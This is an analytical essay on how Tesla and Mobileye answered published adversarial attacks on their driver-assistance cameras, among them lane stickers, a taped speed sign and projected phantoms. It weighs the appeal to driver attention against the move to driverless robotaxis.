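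Tesla replied that it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack in software updates before the team reported it. It called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla made the same argument about both the wiper and lane attacks in a longer email quoted in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*. It added that the report did not qualify for an award from its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

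Tesla replied that this attack is unlikely because a driver could steer back, but that doesn't affect whether someone will put stickers on a road.

Sato and colleagues point out that Tencent's team placed its stickers where the road had no lane lines, which is outside the conditions lane centring is designed for. This would have been a better argument for Tesla than the one it made, but Tesla would have had trouble using it because it maintained that operating limits do not apply to a Level 2 system.

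### Mobileye and the taped speed limit

McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019, and Mobileye on 3 October, that a strip of tape on a speed limit sign had made a camera read 35 mph as 85. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither planned to address the problem in existing cars. Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research, said a sizable number of those cars were still on the road and could not take the newer hardware.

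Mobileye defended its camera in a statement reported by Claims Journal (2020). It said that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, that the camera was designed to assist a driver and not for autonomous driving, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other sources such as crowdsourced maps.

The claim that human drivers would misread the sign too could easily be tested by showing it to people from a moving car. The press accounts mention no such test by Mobileye, and The Drive reports that the researchers had looked for alterations that a person would still easily read as 35. The claim also weakens Mobileye's other defence, because a driver who read the sign as 85 could not use it to correct the camera and would have to judge the limit from the street.

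Mobileye was probably right about the purpose of its camera, but Tesla had connected the camera's speed reading to cruise control. A supplier can describe a part accurately without addressing how a carmaker uses it, so owners of these cars needed an answer from Tesla, which did not respond to reporters. Mobileye's point about maps applied to future vehicles, not to a Tesla built in 2016.

### Two replies to the phantom experiments

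Before the McAfee case, Mobileye faced questions about a drone that projected a false speed limit for the Mobileye 630 to read. A reporter for Ars Technica's *Signs from above* joined a call on which the company's senior executives refused to call the demonstration spoofing, a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. In the reporter's summary of their position, the camera had seen an image of a street sign and correctly accepted it. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* attributes almost identical words to Mobileye, as relayed by the researchers, so the wording may not be the company's own.

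By the reasoning in Mobileye's two replies, very little would count as an attack. It did not count the taped sign, which it said would fool a person, or the projection, which it said a person would recognise as fake. That leaves alterations that a person neither misreads nor notices, such as a pattern that looks like dirt. An attentive driver helps least against these, because the driver has no warning until the car starts to move wrongly.

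Mobileye had a point about the software. Nassi and colleagues also say that phantoms are not bugs that a programmer could patch. They call them a fundamental flaw in detectors that nobody trained to tell real objects from fake ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a product can be unsafe when it works as designed. ISO 21448 was written because such products can be unsafe.

The executives also said that this level of image recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous cars, because other inputs such as GPS would conflict with a false sign. Their argument is plausible for the projected 90 km/h limit, but not for a false stop sign, which a car designed to be cautious would obey even if its map showed none.

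Tesla declined to comment on the same team's findings, according to Threatpost, saying it could not discuss the behaviour of a modified car. The researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. A company can reasonably refuse to answer for software it has not released, but the researchers said they had left the stop-sign test out of their paper for this reason. They also said the change had not affected the car when it braked for a projected figure or followed projected lines into the oncoming lane. Tesla's objection has also become outdated, because its customers now use supervised software that responds to stop signs. When the team later published its billboard test, Tesla argued instead that Autopilot is for fully attentive drivers.

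### Disclosure in private

Companies sometimes respond more constructively to researchers than to reporters. In August 2020, Sato and colleagues told 13 developers of lane-centring systems about the dirty road patch attack. Ten replied that they had begun to investigate, and some met the team. The researchers do not name the companies or report what the investigations found, so the replies are evidence that companies took an interest, but not that they fixed the problem.

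The clearest example of a manufacturer's response from 2025 is a condition that the car models stay anonymous. Wang and colleagues agreed to it when they informed the makers of all four production cars they had tested, including C2, the one that two patches had fooled. Their paper includes no company's opinion of the results.

Because the paper does not name C2, someone who owns one of its five candidate models has, without further information, a one-in-five chance of owning it. They cannot ask a dealer whether an update has fixed the problem, and the four unaffected models also fall under suspicion. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model. Wang and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for testing an unidentified vehicle, because nobody could tell how representative it was.

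Anonymity gives the company time to repair the software before attackers know which car to target. This protects little when the list has only five entries, because an attacker could borrow and test all five cars. Security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the details whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. A similar rule would have let the owners of C2 eventually learn about the flaw in their cars.

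### What each reply would have to show

Only one of the five main replies rests directly on the driver.

| Reply | Who gave it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver must stay attentive | Tesla, to Tencent and Ben-Gurion University | Takeover times for this error, from people used to the system |
| The sign would fool a person too | Mobileye, to McAfee | A test with human drivers |
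| The detector worked as designed | Mobileye, to Ben-Gurion University | A safety analysis of what the car does with the reading |
| Maps or other sensors would catch it | Mobileye, in both cases | The rule that cars on sale follow when sources disagree |
| The tested configuration was not released | Tesla, to Ben-Gurion University | A repeat of the test on released software |

Some statements mix these. When Mobileye said it had built its camera to assist a human, it was relying on the driver without mentioning the driver's attention. The table omits promises to investigate because they are not claims about safety. The useful response to such a promise is to ask for a date and a result.

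### The case for relying on attention

A Level 2 system is designed to work with a person watching the road. A researcher who tests only the software has tested part of the product, and may report a danger that the software and driver together would handle. The law in most places also requires the driver to supervise, and NHTSA has accepted that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible.

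A person can also often read a sign that the software misses, and can catch errors that no engineer anticipated, whether they come from a sticker, mud or low sun. By contrast, a defence against one type of patch may not work against another.

Attacks are also rare. The Ben-Gurion researchers said in 2020 that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside an experiment. Povolny thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would use McAfee's method before truly autonomous vehicles were on the road. Crashes involving Tesla's supervised software, one of them fatal, have already happened in glare or fog. A company with limited engineering staff could reasonably work on those conditions first and rely on drivers to handle the occasional altered sign.

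### The case against

A legal duty to correct the car does not make a driver likely to succeed. In IIHS's month-long studies, drivers grew less attentive as they got used to the system. Even a fully attentive driver may not be able to counter Sato and colleagues' road patch. They calculated that on a local road, the patch has to move a car only about 29 centimetres to push it over the lane line.

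Much of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to supervise the system. A Tesla owner has at least seen the instructions and chosen to switch on Autopilot. Other drivers haven't made that choice, but they can still be in a crash if a sticker makes the car steer across a junction into oncoming traffic, or if the car brakes for a phantom obstacle in front of a truck.

The argument that drivers must pay attention is even weaker if the company's marketing encouraged them to relax. A California judge found Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misleading, and a buyer who took the name literally would have poorly understood the duty that Tesla described to Tencent's researchers.

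The practical objection to this reply is that a manufacturer can give it instead of fixing the flaw. Tencent's researchers suggested that the software should recognise when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it. Nassi and colleagues built a check for phantoms that uses only the existing camera. Neither idea requires a new sensor, though a manufacturer would have to test that it did not cause other errors. Tesla released updates for the flaw behind the gamepad attack, but it responded to the sticker attack by reminding drivers of their duty. It may have improved its lane detection since then, but its own account of the problem gave it no reason to.

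### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued more broadly that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

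One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent a signal to close a relief valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and they made matters worse by acting on their mistaken belief.

Perception attacks leave the driver especially exposed to blame, because the attacker is often gone and a phantom leaves no trace. The police may find that the car stopped on a clear road for no visible reason, and the manufacturer can point to a manual that says drivers must supervise.

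A manufacturer could reply that drivers have much more control than Elish's operators did. The staff at Three Mile Island could not see the valve, but a driver can see the road, can override the car, and chose to turn the system on. Blaming the driver also doesn't have to excuse the company. The Florida jury in the Benavides case divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver who had reached for his phone. If drivers expected manufacturers to take all the blame, some would probably watch the road even less.

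This reply is convincing if the driver was looking at a phone and had several seconds to react, but much less so if the driver was watching and had under a second. Elish's argument is about people with limited control, so whether it applies depends on how much control the driver had in each attack.

### A test for the appeal to attention

Six questions help to establish whether a company can fairly rely on the driver:

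1. Can the driver perceive the error, either before the car acts on it or as it does?
2. Is there time to correct it at the speeds at which people use the feature?
3. Does the car enforce attention, including where the driver is looking?
4. Does the company's marketing describe the same duty as its reply?
5. Are people outside the car protected if the driver reacts slowly?
6. Will the same component run in a car without a driver?

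The reply that the driver must supervise the car fails for any attack in which even a fully attentive driver could not perceive the error or correct it in time. If the car does not enforce attention, or its marketing contradicts the driver's duty to supervise, the company has done too little to secure the behaviour it relies on. The company needs stronger evidence for its reply when the attack endangers other people. If the component will also be used in driverless vehicles, the company needs to fix it even when the reply is fair for the car on sale.

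The table applies these questions to Tesla's 2019 reply about the wipers and the stickers, and to Mobileye's 2020 statement that it had built its camera to assist a driver.

| Question | Wipers on a dry windscreen (Tesla) | Stickers at a junction (Tesla) | Taped speed limit (Mobileye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the driver perceive it? | Yes, at once | Probably only when the car drifts | Yes, from the speed and the street |
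| Is there time? | Yes | Between one and two seconds | About 11 seconds to reach 85 mph |
| Is attention enforced? | Hardly matters | Weakly | Weakly, but the driver has just set the speed |
| Does the marketing agree? | Hardly matters | No | Not Tesla's, and Tesla sold the car |
| Are others protected? | Little danger to them | No | Only if the driver brakes early |
| Will it run without a driver? | Possibly, with little at stake | Some form of lane detection will | Mobileye said it had not designed it for that |

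If the car has 20 metres to cross at the junction, it takes 1.8 seconds at 25 mph and 1.3 seconds at 35 mph. Drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator reached their full steering correction about 1.5 seconds after the error began. An attentive driver might therefore just recover at 25 mph but would probably be in the oncoming lane at 35 mph. The stickers would have given little warning, since Packet Storm describes them as nearly invisible to drivers.

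Tesla made the same argument about the wipers and the stickers in one sentence. It was a fair argument for the wipers, because a driver annoyed by wipers on dry glass can take their time switching them off, but a poor one for the stickers.

Mobileye's argument about the human driver holds up better. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would need about 11 seconds to reach 85 mph, which gives the driver ample time to brake. The argument is weaker if a different alteration makes the same camera read the sign as 45, because the driver may not notice and the car would then have about 65% more kinetic energy in a collision than at the true limit.

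### When the company removes the driver

Tesla's robotaxi service has made the last of the six questions urgent. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides with no monitor in the car (Geo News, *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*), although observers saw other cars following them. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

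Tesla said on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers driverless rides, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

The Cybercab, a two-seater, has no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy one, with deliveries planned for December. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis still have a steering wheel, but the software reportedly ignores a passenger who turns it, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety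 Drivers In This US City*.

In 2019 Tesla's defence was that a driver could override Autopilot "by using the steering wheel or brakes". A passenger in a Cybercab cannot do that. Tesla's remote staff cannot do it at normal driving speeds either, since they may take over only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less.

Tesla may not be able to cite stored maps as a defense as easily as Waymo can. Sato and colleagues cite a 2020 report that Tesla had rejected high-definition maps for Autopilot as a "non-scalable approach". That concerned an older driver-assistance product, and the robotaxis may use more map data. If they do, Tesla would need to explain what the car does when the map and the cameras disagree.

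In 2020, Povolny hoped that companies would deal with these flaws before truly autonomous cars arrived. Tesla could show that it has done so by repeating Tencent's sticker test and the Ben-Gurion phantom tests on its current driverless software and publishing the results. Tencent tested a 2018 version of Autopilot, so its experiment does not show that a Cybercab would follow the stickers.
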